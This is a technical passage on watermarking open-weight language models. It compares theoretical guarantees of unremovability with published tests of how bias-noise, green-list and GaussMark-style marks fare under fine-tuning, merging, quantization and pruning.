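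A mark is unremovable if every efficient adversary has only a negligible chance of winning. "Negligible" means the chance shrinks extremely fast as the marked part of the model grows, so the definition gives no figure for a model of a particular size.

The fourth step compares the new model with the original. The adversary never sees the original, so they have to produce a good model without knowing exactly what one looks like.

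### Secret noise in the biases

OpenStamp includes a bias-noise scheme in its comparison. For each of the n tokens in the vocabulary, the issuer draws a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation ε, and adds it to that token's output bias. The list of these numbers, Δ, is the detection key. If the original biases are w*, the issuer releases w* + Δ.

One detector examines the weights of a suspect model. It subtracts the original biases from the suspect's biases c and takes the inner product of the result with Δ. In other words, it multiplies each token's difference by that token's secret number and adds up the products:

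score = Σ (c_t − w*_t) Δ_t.

Suppose there are only three tokens, with secret numbers +0.5, −0.3 and +0.1. The marked model's biases differ from the original's by these numbers, so its score is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.35. An adversary who doesn't know them changes the biases by +0.2, +0.4 and −0.3. This changes the score by 0.10 − 0.12 − 0.03 = −0.05, leaving it at 0.30. With thousands of tokens, the gains and losses from changes made without knowing the secret numbers cancel more completely.

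The full score of an untouched marked model is about ε²n. The detector reports a mark if the suspect model scores above a set fraction of this and its biases are close enough to the marked ones.

A second detector needs only a text. It adds up the secret numbers of the tokens in the text, counting repeated tokens once. Marked text contains more tokens with positive numbers, so its sum tends to be higher. Christ and colleagues show that this sum approximates the inner product when the text is varied enough. The sum also detected more marked texts than a count of the tokens with positive numbers, because the tokens with the largest changes are the best evidence.

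### Why blind changes barely move the score

A set of n biases is a point in n-dimensional space. The original and marked models are two points about ε√n apart. The detector's threshold is a flat boundary between them, perpendicular to the line joining them, and models on the marked side count as marked. The shortest way across the boundary is straight back towards the original, but the adversary doesn't know that direction.

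Let v be the step from the marked biases back to the original ones, and u the change that the adversary makes. The score is then

(v − u) · v = ‖v‖² − u · v,

where ‖v‖ is the length of v. The first term is about ε²n, and the adversary needs u · v to cancel most of it. If every direction of v is equally likely from the adversary's point of view, u · v is a normal random variable with mean 0 and standard deviation ε‖u‖, whichever direction the adversary chooses.

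If the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, like Llama 2's, and an adversary adds noise as strong as the mark, the first term is 32,000ε². The second typically has a magnitude of about 179ε² and is as likely to raise the score as to lower it. The attack therefore typically shifts the score by about half of 1%.

A larger change has a proportionally larger effect, and the adversary might also be lucky. The proof allows for luck of about √(log n) standard deviations, or 3.2 in this example, which a single attempt would exceed less than once in a thousand times. Even with that much luck, the adversary needs a change of order εn/√(log n):

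| Change to the biases | Length | With n = 32,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the mark | ε√n | 179ε |
| Removing it with the key | ε√n | 179ε |
| Removing it without the key | εn/√(log n) | about 9,900ε |

Removing the watermark without the key takes a change about 56 times as large as embedding it. With logarithms to base 2 the ratio is 46, so the theorem supports only "roughly fifty". This estimate also ignores constant factors. For example, if the detector's threshold were half the full score, the adversary would need only half as large a change.

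The marked model is close to the original, so a model that is far from one is far from the other. The proof uses this distance as its measure of lost quality, and its conclusion is that a model without the mark must be a bad one. However, someone with the key can subtract Δ, the change that added the mark, and recover the original with no loss.

### What the adversary must not know

The first assumption is that an adversary who has seen the marked model considers the original biases equally likely to lie in any direction from the marked ones, with the same spread ε for every token. The adversary therefore has no idea which tokens the mark has made too common.

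Anyone with the marked model and a collection of ordinary text can get a good estimate of a token's secret number. Suppose the number is +0.5, which makes the token up to 65% more likely. If the token makes up one in 1,000 tokens of ordinary writing, it occurs about 1,000 times in a million tokens, with random variation of a few per cent. The model's holder can run it over the same text, compare the token's average predicted probability with its actual frequency, and lower the bias until the two agree. Further training on ordinary text makes this kind of correction automatically. The correction works less well for rare tokens, but these also contribute less to the detector's evidence.

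Christ and colleagues acknowledge that the adversary must have some uncertainty about high-quality text, since otherwise it could train its own model. But the theorem requires much more than an adversary that can't train a language model. An adversary with far too little data to train one may still have enough to estimate 32,000 biases.

Distance is also an imperfect measure of quality. Adding the same number, however large, to every bias leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits. By the theorem's measure, this harmless change could count as a severe loss of quality.

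The proof for the text detector needs further assumptions. The adversary may change only the output biases. The text must have enough different tokens, and the model must have been choosing among several similarly likely tokens at a large enough share of positions. Christ and colleagues argue that someone who removed the mark by changing other weights could use the resulting model to work out how to remove it by changing only the biases, but they leave a formal proof to future work.

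The guarantee is weak for texts of ordinary length. The chance of missing a marked text is at most about exp(−ε⁴T), where T is the number of different tokens in the text. With ε = 0.3 and T = 100, the detector could miss up to about 44% of marked texts. The test texts were about 300 tokens long, and most had fewer than 100 different tokens.

The detector did better in practice than this bound requires. On OPT-1.3B, a small open model, it found at least 80% of the marked texts when ε was 0.5 or more. Christ and colleagues also simulated an adversary who adds random noise to the biases of the larger OPT-6.7B. With noise as strong as the mark, the detector still found more than 80% of the marked texts when ε was at least 0.6. With noise five times as strong, detection failed more often, but another model scored the texts at nearly zero out of 100, compared with about 60 for unmarked text.

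These tests confirm that random damage ruins the model before it reliably hides the mark. But random noise is the attack that should fail given the geometry, so testing it shows little about an adversary who uses text to find out which biases are wrong.

### Models without output biases

Gloaguen and colleagues raise the simpler objection that no prominent open model has output biases, so a holder can disable the added ones and recover the original model. They therefore consider the mark not durable for current models.

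This does not contradict the theorem, because the proof requires the adversary to be uncertain about the original output biases. If the original model had no output biases, the adversary knows that they were all zero.

An issuer could instead train a model with output biases from the start and keep their original values secret. Setting the biases to zero would then delete something the model had learned. This would make removal harder, but it would not restore the theorem's guarantee, because a holder could still estimate better values than zero from ordinary text.

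Another option is to put the noise in a matrix that every model needs, as GaussMark does. The theorem about the weight detector holds for any list of numbers, and the advantage grows with the length of the list. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million entries, which raises the ratio between removal and embedding from about 50 to about 1,000. However, this theorem applies only if the inspector has the suspect weights, and the proof for text covers only biases. The assumption of symmetric uncertainty is also no more realistic for a matrix, because the holder can again learn from further training on text in which direction to change the weights.

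A different kind of theorem makes no assumptions about what the adversary knows. For marks like OpenStamp's, *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification* (Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard, 2026) bounds how much of the evidence a change of a given size in the logits can destroy.

### Wandering away from a marked text

The best-known negative result concerns watermarks in a model's output. In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) call a watermark strong if no efficient attacker can erase it without making the output significantly worse. They prove that, under two assumptions, strong watermarks are impossible even if the issuer keeps the key secret. The result also covers marks that the issuer embeds by changing the model itself.

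Zhang and colleagues start from the observation that an attacker doesn't have to preserve a text's meaning. A student who wants to hide an AI-written essay can hand in any other essay that would get the same grade. The attacker needs two abilities:

- **Judging quality.** The attacker can tell whether a new text answers the prompt at least as well as the marked one.
- **Making small changes.** The attacker can change the text at random, for example by replacing a phrase, with a reasonable chance of keeping its quality. A long enough chain of such changes must be able to lead from any good answer to any other.

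The attacker replaces a phrase and keeps the new version if it is at least as good as the old one. Otherwise, the attacker goes back to the old version and tries another replacement. Repeating this produces a random walk through the good answers to the prompt.

Suppose there are a million good answers and the detector's false-positive rate is 1%. For a typical key, only about 10,000 of the answers can count as marked. The walk starts at one of these, but after enough steps its position no longer depends on where it started. The key doesn't influence the steps, so the detector is no more likely to flag the final answer than a text written without the model. The attacker therefore escapes detection about 99% of the time. The issuer could prevent this only by letting the detector flag many more of the good answers, which would also flag many more innocent writers.

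The basic version of the theorem gives the attacker a success rate of about 49.5%, because it assumes that the walk works only for answers of at least typical quality. If the walk also works for lower-quality answers, the success rate can come close to 99%. The attacker has to try at most on the order of t/p changes, where t is the number of steps until the walk's position barely depends on where it started, and p is the chance that a change preserves quality.

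Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on news articles generated by Llama-2-7B using three generation-time watermarks. A small open model generated new phrases, and a model trained on human preferences, with help from GPT-3.5, judged the results. The average detection score for the green-list scheme fell from 6.2 to 1.6 standard deviations, and the other two marks weakened similarly. GPT-4, which took no part in the attack, preferred the original texts only slightly. The attack needed the judge to preserve quality. When the small model wrote whole articles by itself, GPT-4 strongly preferred the marked text in all 40 comparisons.

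An average of 1.6 is just below 1.645, the threshold for a 5% false-positive rate, so the test would presumably still have detected the watermark in some of the altered texts. Zhang and colleagues expected more steps to weaken the mark further. They also found the attack worked on two image watermarks, with a slight loss of quality.

### What the random walk leaves open

The theorem does not rule out weak watermarks, which only have to survive particular changes, such as light editing. An issuer can still use these to catch people who copy a model's answer directly. The theorem also does not apply to prompts with one good answer, such as a request to solve a set of equations in a fixed format, but the issuer can't mark such predictable answers either.

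Ownership marks are also a separate problem. The theorem does not give a value for t, the length of the walk, so a long report could need very many steps.

The attack is also of limited use to someone who needs the text to make specific points, because after thousands of replacements an essay may be equally good but argue something else. The attacker has to repeat the work for every text, so someone who has the weights would usually find it more convenient to remove the watermark from the model once.

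The positive and negative theorems are compatible because their adversaries have different abilities. The attacker in Zhang and colleagues' negative result can judge quality, while Christ and colleagues' adversary must get close to a hidden original without knowing which direction it lies in. Christ and colleagues cite the negative result as a reason for limiting what the adversary knows. Zhang and colleagues' assumption is more realistic, because someone can test an altered model on ordinary text or ask another model to grade its answers. Free models are also much better at judging quality now than GPT-3.5 was in 2023, as Zhang and colleagues expected.

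Later positive results for generated content still depend on secrets. For example, *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access*, an October 2026 paper on image generators, describes a sampling procedure that needs a secret key to produce marked images. Because the watermark is added during generation, someone who holds the weights could leave it out.

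### Programs that can carry an unremovable mark

Cryptographers have proved much stronger results about ordinary programs. In *Watermarking Cryptographic Capabilities*, Cohen, Holmgren and colleagues (2015) showed how to mark a program that computes a pseudo-random function. No efficient attacker, whatever the strategy, can turn the marked program into an unmarked one that still gives the right output on even a small fraction of inputs. They also showed how to mark programs that decrypt or sign messages.

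In some schemes for watermarking programs, the issuer keeps the key for adding marks secret but publishes the key for detecting them. Anyone can then check a program for the mark, and having the detection key does not help an attacker remove it. Text watermarks have no such guarantee so far. According to *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* (2025), existing constructions are provably not robust against an adversary who has the detection key, and it is still unknown whether any construction could be.

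Barak and colleagues proved that, if a technique called indistinguishability obfuscation exists, a mark can be unremovable only if the marked program sometimes behaves differently from the original. The technique rewrites a program so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs of the same size it came from. If the mark never changed the output, an attacker could obfuscate the marked program, and no detector could distinguish the result from an obfuscated unmarked program. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the marked program err on a negligible share of inputs, which is too few for users to notice but can be enough for the mark to survive.

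The earlier construction also needs obfuscation, which later work such as *Watermarking PRFs under Standard Assumptions* avoids. But the positive results still cover only cryptographic functions. *Composability in Watermarking Schemes* (2024) lists pseudo-random functions, decryption and trapdoor functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse without a secret).

A function that outsiders can learn from its outputs cannot carry this kind of mark. An attacker can run the marked program on many inputs and give the results to a learning algorithm, which produces a new program. The marked program almost always gives the same outputs as the original, so the algorithm would almost certainly have produced the same program from the original. A detector that flagged the new program would therefore also falsely flag programs learned from the unmarked original. The attack fails on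 pseudo-random functions because nobody can learn them, since even a million outputs don't help to predict the next one.

The argument applies most directly to ownership marks in AI models. A mark such as VertMark's appears only when someone enters a secret trigger word. If an attacker trains a new model on the marked model's answers to ordinary questions, the examples need not contain the trigger, and without it they would not teach the new model the secret behaviour.

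Output marks are different because they affect nearly every answer. Gu and colleagues found that a model trained on marked text can learn the mark too. To avoid this, the attacker has to train on human writing or on the output of an unmarked model. Existing language models show that a computer can learn language from human text, so the attacker's main obstacle is the cost of training.

### Holders with less computing power

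*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) includes the computing power needed for removal in its definition of a watermark. The paper studies ownership marks in classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. To test a suspect model, the issuer gives it secret inputs that look ordinary but that a copy of the marked model misclassifies. The mark is unremovable if no holder of the model can classify these inputs correctly within a given limit on computing power.

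The definition also protects independent developers. Someone who trains a model from scratch with as much computing power as the issuer must be able to answer the questions correctly, or the issuer would falsely accuse them of copying. A holder of the marked model who has that much power can also train a new model from scratch and discard the marked one. The mark can therefore be unremovable only for holders with less computing power than the issuer.

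Głuch and colleagues prove that at least one of three things exists for every learnable classification task:

- a watermark that weaker holders can't remove;
- a defence that lets the holder of a model either answer an attacker's questions correctly or recognise that they are unusual;
- a set of questions that look ordinary but fool every model trained with similar resources.

The last possibility doesn't help an issuer, because independently trained models would also answer the questions wrongly.

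If learning the task takes S operations, the theorem guarantees only that the watermark resists holders who can perform somewhat fewer than √S operations. If S is 10²⁰, for example, √S is ten billion, and an ordinary laptop can perform that many operations in about a second. This guarantee is a minimum, so a real mark might resist far stronger holders, but a legislator could not rely on it to protect a model from anyone with a modern computer.

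A failed attack doesn't prove that a mark is unremovable either. Wurm (2026) concludes in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* that it shows only that this particular attacker's candidate network failed. Wurm treats removal as finding a network within a given size limit that gives the same answers as the marked one on all ordinary inputs but fails to respond correctly to at least one secret trigger. The paper examines how hard it is to decide whether such a network exists, given the marked network and its triggers. Even checking one candidate can be very hard, and proving that a mark is unremovable means ruling out all of them.

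In Wurm's version of the problem, a suitable unmarked network always exists if the size limit allows a few more nodes. An added node could do nothing on ordinary inputs but switch on for one of the triggers and change the answer. To build it, an attacker would have to know roughly where the triggers are. Wurm asks whether an unmarked network exists, whereas an issuer who relies on a secret mark only needs such a network to be hard to find.

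### What the adversary lacks

Banknotes are also secure only against counterfeiters who lack the right paper, inks and presses. Most counterfeiters lack these, although the makers of supernotes apparently had them. The theorems about model watermarks assume an adversary who lacks the data and computing power to build a good model, or who at least doesn't know what the unmarked original looked like.

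A holder of marked weights is much closer to success than an ordinary counterfeiter, who has some finished notes but no press. The holder has a working model that can already write good text, and only has to correct the small part that carries the mark.

A good unmarked model is also easier to share than a printing press. Every counterfeiter needs a press, but one developer can give every holder of a marked model a way around the mark by releasing an unmarked one that is good enough. The proofs can therefore help an issuer most when its model is clearly better than any unmarked model people can download. That advantage lasts only until another developer releases an unmarked model that is about as good.

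## Testing whether a mark survives changes to the weights

No proof guarantees that a mark will survive what people do to a model after they download it, so a developer has to measure how much change the mark survives. The developer should do this before release, while it can still choose a different mark. Central banks likewise try to counterfeit a new feature before they put it on banknotes.

### Attacking a feature before issuing it

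Central banks imitate their own features at the Copenhagen laboratory, using equipment and materials that anyone can buy. According to Central Banking, the Bank of England tested every feature of its new polymer notes there, as well as the polymer itself, before it approved the final design. The Bank of Canada tested nearly all the features of its Frontier series there. Norges Bank, Norway's central bank, chose a security thread so new that it printed trial notes to see how the thread behaved. It also tried to counterfeit its own notes during the tests.

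The laboratory has three full-time technicians, and each member bank spends two or three weeks a year there. The Federal Reserve spent $41,000 on it in 2012, about 1% of its research budget for deterring counterfeits. Companies that sell security features may hear how their features performed, but they usually don't take part in the tests.

In watermark research, the people who invent a mark often also choose the attacks used to test it. Gloaguen et al. and Shekhar et al. are useful exceptions, since they mainly tested marks that other people had designed.

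The laboratory's members sign a confidentiality agreement, which keeps counterfeiters from learning which imitations came close. Anyone can learn from published watermark tests which attacks came close. A developer could test its marked model privately with both the published attacks and new ones, but outsiders would then have to trust its account of the results.

### What a fair test includes

Gloaguen and colleagues surveyed the research literature and popular models on Hugging Face to find out how people change open weights. They settled on four kinds of change: quantization, merging, fine-tuning and pruning, which sets some weights to zero to save memory. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. LoRA, a lighter and very popular form of fine-tuning, freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones.

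They merged each marked model θ_m with its unmarked original θ, using a common method called spherical interpolation (SLERP):

θ_merged = [ sin((1 − t)Ω) · θ_m + sin(tΩ) · θ ] / sin Ω.

Here t is the original's share of the mixture and Ω is the angle between the two sets of weights. If the two models are very similar, the result is close to a plain weighted average. This merge is impossible if the developer keeps its original weights private, so the test is harsher than most merges in practice.

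The test texts should resemble what people will use the changed model to write. A model fine-tuned on mathematics will mostly answer mathematical questions, so the mark's detection rate on news stories is of limited interest.

The unmarked texts also matter because they determine the false-positive rate. Xue and colleagues set their threshold to flag 1% of a sample of human writing, then tested it on other text. It flagged 1.06% of fresh human writing, 1.28% of the unmarked model's output and 0.82% of an unrelated model's output. With many AI models in use, a threshold that held only for human writing could produce many false positives.

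Gloaguen and colleagues allowed a false positive rate of 5% in their main test. They consider this rate high for practical use, but chose it because it is common in watermarking research and suits the strength of the marks then available.

A test also has to check that the changed model is still worth using. Shekhar and colleagues decided in advance to allow only changes that raised perplexity by at most 10%. They used one batch of texts to pick the permitted change that hid the mark most often, then measured its effect on a fresh batch. Choosing and measuring on the same texts would have exaggerated the attack's success, because the chosen change would have come out ahead partly by luck.

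Honest users and deliberate removers often make the same changes, but a designer should read the results differently for each. The typical detection rate after popular changes matters for honest users, but removers will look for the change that works best, so for them the designer needs the lowest detection rate among all changes that leave the model useful. Researchers can measure the typical rate fairly well, but they can only put an upper limit on the lowest one, because someone with the weights may find a better attack.

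### The marks available in 2025

Gloaguen and colleagues marked Llama-2-7B in several ways, changed the weights and had each model continue 100 news articles for 200 tokens. These are the detection rates at 5% false positives for three of the marks:

| Change to the marked model | Distilled green list | GaussMark | Noise in the output bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| 4-bit quantization, three methods | 98–99% | 95–97% | 98–99% |
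| Half the weights set to zero, three methods | 98–100% | 91–97% | Not tested |
| Equal merge with the original | 50% | 68% | 93% |
| Light fine-tuning on web text, 500 steps | 76% | 86% | 94% |
| Full fine-tuning on web text, 500 steps | 35% | 48% | 24% |
| Full fine-tuning on web text, 2,500 steps | 22% | 29% | 23% |
| Full fine-tuning on mathematics, 2,500 steps | 55% | 66% | 51% |

With only 100 texts per test, a detection rate near 50% could easily be off by ten points, so small differences between the marks mean little, but the overall pattern is clear. Pruning and quantization are both meant to preserve what a model does, and both also preserve the mark. Full fine-tuning on web text made every mark close to useless within 500 steps. The detection rate for a fourth mark, a distilled version of a different watermark, dropped from 81% to 9%, barely above the detector's 5% false positive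 rate.

The bias noise did well after merging partly because of the merging formula. The original model has no output bias, so the method treats the angle Ω as a right angle, and an equal merge keeps sin 45°, or 71%, of the noise. A plain average would have kept 50%.

Training on web text damages the mark so much because web text covers every kind of writing, and the training corrects the mark's small departures from ordinary word frequencies in all of them. Xue and colleagues tested this explanation by fine-tuning a marked model on different texts. Fine-tuning on marked text preserved the mark, but fine-tuning on ordinary text or on text with the mark's preferences reversed weakened it badly.

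Removing the mark also did not make the text worse by the usual measure, perplexity. The green-list model's perplexity improved from 6.6 to 5.7 after 500 steps of full fine-tuning on web text.

Fine-tuning on mathematics damaged the mark less, but Gloaguen and colleagues measured the rates in the table on news stories. When the same models answered mathematical questions, none of the marks proved durable. The training had removed the mark mainly from the kind of text the new model would write.

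They also tested longer training on the mark, using GPT-2, a small older model. The standard version learned the green lists from about 40 million tokens, and the longer-trained version from about 9 billion. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on web text, the detector found 63% of the longer-trained version's texts at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 47% for the standard version. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the rates were 81% and 48%.

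A third model learned the green lists from the start of its training and never saw unmarked targets. It did best after mathematics, at 91%, but reached only 57% after web text. Longer teaching did not keep helping. In a separate series of runs, a model taught on about 1.4 billion tokens kept its mark better than models taught on several times as many.

### OpenStamp after instruction training

Many people who download a base model train it to follow instructions, and *OpenStamp* reports what this does to a mark. The developers trained each marked model on a public collection of instructions and answers. They then had it continue news articles and answer new instructions. These are the detection rates at 1% false positives:

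| Mark and model | News articles | Answers to instructions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenStamp, Llama-2-7B | 100% | 69.9% |
| Noise in the output bias, Llama-2-7B | 96.5% | 70.7% |
| GaussMark, Llama-2-7B | 77.5% | 30.1% |
| Distilled green list, Llama-2-7B | 95.2% | 9.0% |
| OpenStamp, Mistral-7B | 99.8% | 45.4% |
| Noise in the output bias, Mistral-7B | 93.9% | 58.9% |

Judged by a model's answers, OpenStamp does about as well as the older bias noise on Llama and somewhat worse on Mistral, though it looks almost perfect on news articles. The answers matter more, because people train a model on instructions to get answers from it.

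Training may not explain the whole gap between the columns. Answers to instructions tend to be more predictable than news stories, so they are harder to mark. The comparison also doesn't include a detection rate for answers before the training.

The instruction training also did not change the output layer, where OpenStamp puts its mark. It did change the earlier layers, which supply the hidden states that select the green lists and determine the original scores. A mark can therefore fade even if none of the weights that carry it change.

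### How much evidence a change can destroy

In November 2026 Shekhar and colleagues independently tested OpenStamp on texts of 64 tokens. Their detector adds up the log-likelihood ratio over the tokens and flags a text if the sum reaches log 100, or about 4.6. Text from the unmarked model can reach this threshold at most 1% of the time, because its likelihood ratio averages exactly 1, and the average would be higher if the ratio reached 100 more often than that. In the test, the detector flagged none of 500 unmarked texts from either model.

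| Change to the marked model | Detected, Llama-2-7B | Detected, Mistral-7B | Change in perplexity (Llama, Mistral) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 85.4% | None |
| 8-bit quantization | 94.8% | 86.0% | +0.6%, +0.1% |
| 30% of weights set to zero | 90.8% | 85.6% | +18.5%, +6.5% |
| Light fine-tuning on web text, 500 steps | 28.8% | 11.6% | −8.9%, −5.1% |

Pruning damaged the models more than the mark, but light fine-tuning hid most of the mark and slightly improved perplexity. As in the instruction test, the fine-tuning did not change the output layer.

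To explain the difference, Shekhar and colleagues look at what a change does to the logits at a single position. Let d be the watermark's adjustment to the logits and r the further adjustment that comes from changing the weights. The span of an adjustment is its largest entry minus its smallest. If k is the average evidence that the marked model's next token provides, and k′ the average after the change, then

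|k′ − k| ≤ span(d) · tanh(span(r)/4).

tanh(x) is close to x when x is small and never exceeds 1, so a change with a small span can destroy only a little evidence, whatever the holder does. A tighter version of the bound also uses the probability of each token.

In the earlier example, "The committee rejected the", OpenStamp favours "proposal", and the next word provides 0.07 units of evidence on average. The most efficient way to halve that evidence is to lower the logit of "proposal" by 0.19, which reduces its probability from 0.48 to 0.43. An adjustment of the same span that raised "plan" and lowered "idea", neither of which the mark favours, would remove far less of it.

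In the experiments, a worst-case adjustment needed an average span of about 0.4 to halve the evidence. Every real change exceeded that. Quantization had an average span of 1.8 on Llama and 1.1 on Mistral, and fine-tuning had 10.4 and 9.0. Even quantization was large enough to ruin the mark, but it didn't, because its errors are almost unrelated to which tokens the mark favours.

The direction of a change matters as well as its size, and a simple approximation captures it:

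k′ − k ≈ Cov(d, r),

where the covariance uses the marked model's probabilities for the next token. It is negative when the change lowers the tokens that the mark raised. For fine-tuning, the formula predicted an average loss of 0.216 units per token on Llama and 0.182 on Mistral, and the measured losses were 0.211 and 0.167. For quantization and pruning, the measured loss was never more than about 0.01. Over 64 tokens, the loss on Llama adds up to about 13.5 units, nearly three times the detection threshold.

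Some of the mark remained. A randomly chosen text from the fine-tuned Llama scored higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one 97.5% of the time, and for Mistral the figure was 93%. As with other weakened marks, a detector would probably catch many more of the fine-tuned models' texts if they were longer.

Shekhar and colleagues also tried to use their bounds to guarantee a maximum share of marked texts that a detector would miss. That maximum was 100% in all eight cases, even for the unchanged models, so the guarantee didn't exclude a detector missing every marked text. The theory explains why some changes are worse than others, but it can't yet support a promise to a regulator. Applying it also requires a limit on r, and an inspector who has only the text doesn't know how the holder changed the weights.

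### Training a mark to survive merging

Hugging Face hosts more than 40,000 merged models, and merging needs no training data. Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, prepare a mark for it in advance. At each step of teaching a model the green lists, they mix its current weights θ_m with the original ones:

θ_mixed = αθ_m + (1 − α)θ,

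with α chosen at random between 0.1 and 1. They then adjust θ_m so that the mixed model, rather than θ_m alone, imitates the marked teacher. The mark has to become strong enough in the weights to show up even after heavy dilution.

They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by fine-tuning one copy on German and another on mathematics, then merging the two. People often make such merges to combine skills. These are the detection rates at 1% false positives, with SLERP for the merge:

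| Model | How the developers trained the mark | English | German | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked model before any change | Ordinary distillation | 98.7% | 98.8% | 95.8% |
| | Against merging | 98.0% | 99.0% | 96.4% |
| Fine-tuned on German | Ordinary distillation | 35.4% | 14.0% | 25.0% |
| | Against merging | 33.8% | 17.1% | 28.5% |
| Fine-tuned on mathematics | Ordinary distillation | 34.9% | 41.4% | 21.4% |
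| | Against merging | 36.1% | 39.8% | 24.4% |
| Equal merge of the two fine-tuned models | Ordinary distillation | 34.8% | 21.6% | 8.3% |
| | Against merging | 47.0% | 70.4% | 53.0% |

Most of the loss in detection came from fine-tuning, before any merging. In the field a model was fine-tuned for, detection fell from about 98% to between 15% and 25%, and the new training method barely helped. The holders were only trying to make the model better at German or mathematics, and the mark faded as a side effect.

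Merging the two models partly restored the mark, but only with the new training method. Each round of fine-tuning had moved the weights in a different direction, and averaging the weights reduces both changes, so a mark that can survive dilution becomes detectable again. When the models were merged with SLERP, the new method raised detection by an average of 25 percentage points and by as much as 51. The mark in the merged model was still far weaker than the original.

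The gains were larger in merges with the unmarked original. For two other watermark designs, training against merging raised the detection rate after an equal merge from about 7% to 88% and from about 2% to 87%, compared with ordinary training. But the training used almost exactly this kind of merge. On a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-3B, detection of the green-list mark rose only from 27% to 45%.

The method moderately degrades the model and takes more computation than ordinary distillation. Perplexity on English text was 3.8 for the unmarked model, 5.4 with ordinary distillation and 5.7 with the new method, and scores on most standard tests stayed within about two points of the unmarked model's. Training took about six hours on eight graphics processors, compared with four hours on four processors for ordinary distillation.

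Xue and colleagues prepare for fine-tuning in a similar way. They use text with the mark's preferences reversed to estimate which change to the weights would erase the mark fastest. During training, they penalise the model if a small step in that direction weakens the mark. On Llama-3-8B, the share of marked texts detected, at a 1% false positive rate, fell from 92% to 28% after the model was merged in equal parts with the original, and to 17% after 1,500 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics. For the best of three older marks, the shares after these changes were 14% and 8%.

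### Whether removal is expensive

The strongest evidence that a mark is hard to remove is the *OpenStamp* test described earlier, in which a model with a newly trained output layer was still useless after 800 million tokens of training. But Shekhar and colleagues kept the existing output layer and trained other parts of the model on about two million tokens. This hid the mark from the detector in most texts, and perplexity improved.

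The ruined model therefore shows only that one clumsy attack does serious damage. It is weak evidence of how much damage removing the mark must do, since a holder will choose the least damaging method that works.

Perplexity on news text can miss damage to a model's other abilities. In the tests by Scharff and colleagues, fine-tuning the ordinarily marked model on mathematics raised its score on a hard mathematics test from 42.0 to 47.1 but lowered its score on a broad test of knowledge from 67.5 to 63.2. Someone who wanted a mathematics model would accept this trade whether or not the model had a mark, but for someone who only wanted to remove the mark, the lower knowledge score would be a small but real loss.

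A better argument for OpenStamp is that its secrets are hard to reconstruct. Its developers simulated an attacker who knows how many green lists there are and tries to work out how the model sorts passages among them. Sortings made with different data or random starting points had agreement scores of 0.37 to 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These results suggest that an attacker would struggle to target the mark precisely, but the fine-tuning that defeated the detector did not require knowing how passages were sorted.

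*MarkTune*, which refines GaussMark, calls its mark "very robust" to attacks on open weights. But GaussMark itself did poorly after fine-tuning, and Scharff and colleagues found that merging the marked model equally with the original cut the detection rate from 89% to 34%. MarkTune may be an improvement, but a designer should want to see it pass the same fine-tuning and merging tests when independent researchers run them.

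These results suggest that anyone who can fine-tune a model of this size can remove the marks with little effort. The marks are useful against people who run a model unmodified, or who only quantize or prune it. These people may be the majority of users, but probably few of them have a strong reason to hide where their text came from.

### Why the results differ

OpenStamp detects 100% of texts after fine-tuning in one paper and 12% in another. Both figures can be right because the tests differ in several ways.

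Text length is probably an important difference between the two tests. *OpenStamp* uses 200-token texts, while Shekhar and colleagues use 64-token texts, which give their detector less than a third as much evidence. Even before any change to the weights, their detector found only 85% of the marked Mistral texts, compared with 100% in the 200-token test.

The thresholds also differ. *OpenStamp* sets its threshold so that the detector flags 1% of human-written passages. The fixed threshold of log 100 guarantees a rate of at most 1% for text from the unmarked model, and the actual rate was probably lower, which would make that test stricter. A stricter threshold can make the same change to the weights look more damaging to a mark. In the tests by Xue and colleagues, one 8-bit quantization method reduced detection from 99% to 93% at a 5% false positive rate, but from 92% to 77% at a 1% rate.

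The training data also matters. The 100% figure comes from a model that was trained on instructions and then wrote news, while the 12% figure comes from a model trained on web text, which includes news.

The number of training steps is a poor measure of how much training took place. Fine-tuning on web text for 500 steps used about 8 million tokens in Gloaguen and colleagues' paper, 12 million in *OpenStamp* and 2 million in Shekhar and colleagues' paper. The type of fine-tuning also matters. In the 2025 tests, the detection rate for the distilled green list after 500 steps was 76% with light fine-tuning and 35% with full fine-tuning.

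Researchers choose how strong to make each mark, and a stronger one survives longer. Durability can therefore be compared fairly only between marks that reduce text quality by about the same amount. A legislature that set a minimum detection rate would also have to specify the text length, the false-positive rate, the changes to the weights and the permitted loss of quality. Otherwise a developer could pass by choosing an easy test.

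### What the tests leave out

The largest model in the main durability tests has about 8 billion weights, and most of the models date from 2023 or 2024. Scharff and colleagues expect their method to extend to larger models without much difficulty but have not tried it. Larger models have more room for a mark and are more expensive to fine-tune. The expense might discourage some holders, but not a company that fine-tunes large models anyway.

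None of these studies tested whether a mark survives reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training reinforces the ones that score well. Gloaguen and colleagues left it out because it was complicated and, in early 2025, still much less common among users of open models than ordinary fine-tuning. Its effect is hard to predict. The mark might survive because the model learns from its own marked answers, and training on marked text preserved the mark in the experiment by Xue and colleagues. But reinforcement learning may make answers more predictable, which would leave less room for the mark.

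Most tests apply one kind of change at a time, but a holder might fine-tune a model, merge it, quantize it and then edit its output. Scharff and colleagues come closest to testing such a sequence with chains of merges and fine-tuning, though these include only two or three merges. They suggest merging with the unmarked original as a quick substitute for testing more complicated histories. With SLERP, this merge gave a lower detection rate than the longer chain in 93% of the cases they compared, so it usually understates how well the mark survives. With TIES, another popular merging method, it gave a higher rate and would have overstated the mark's survival.

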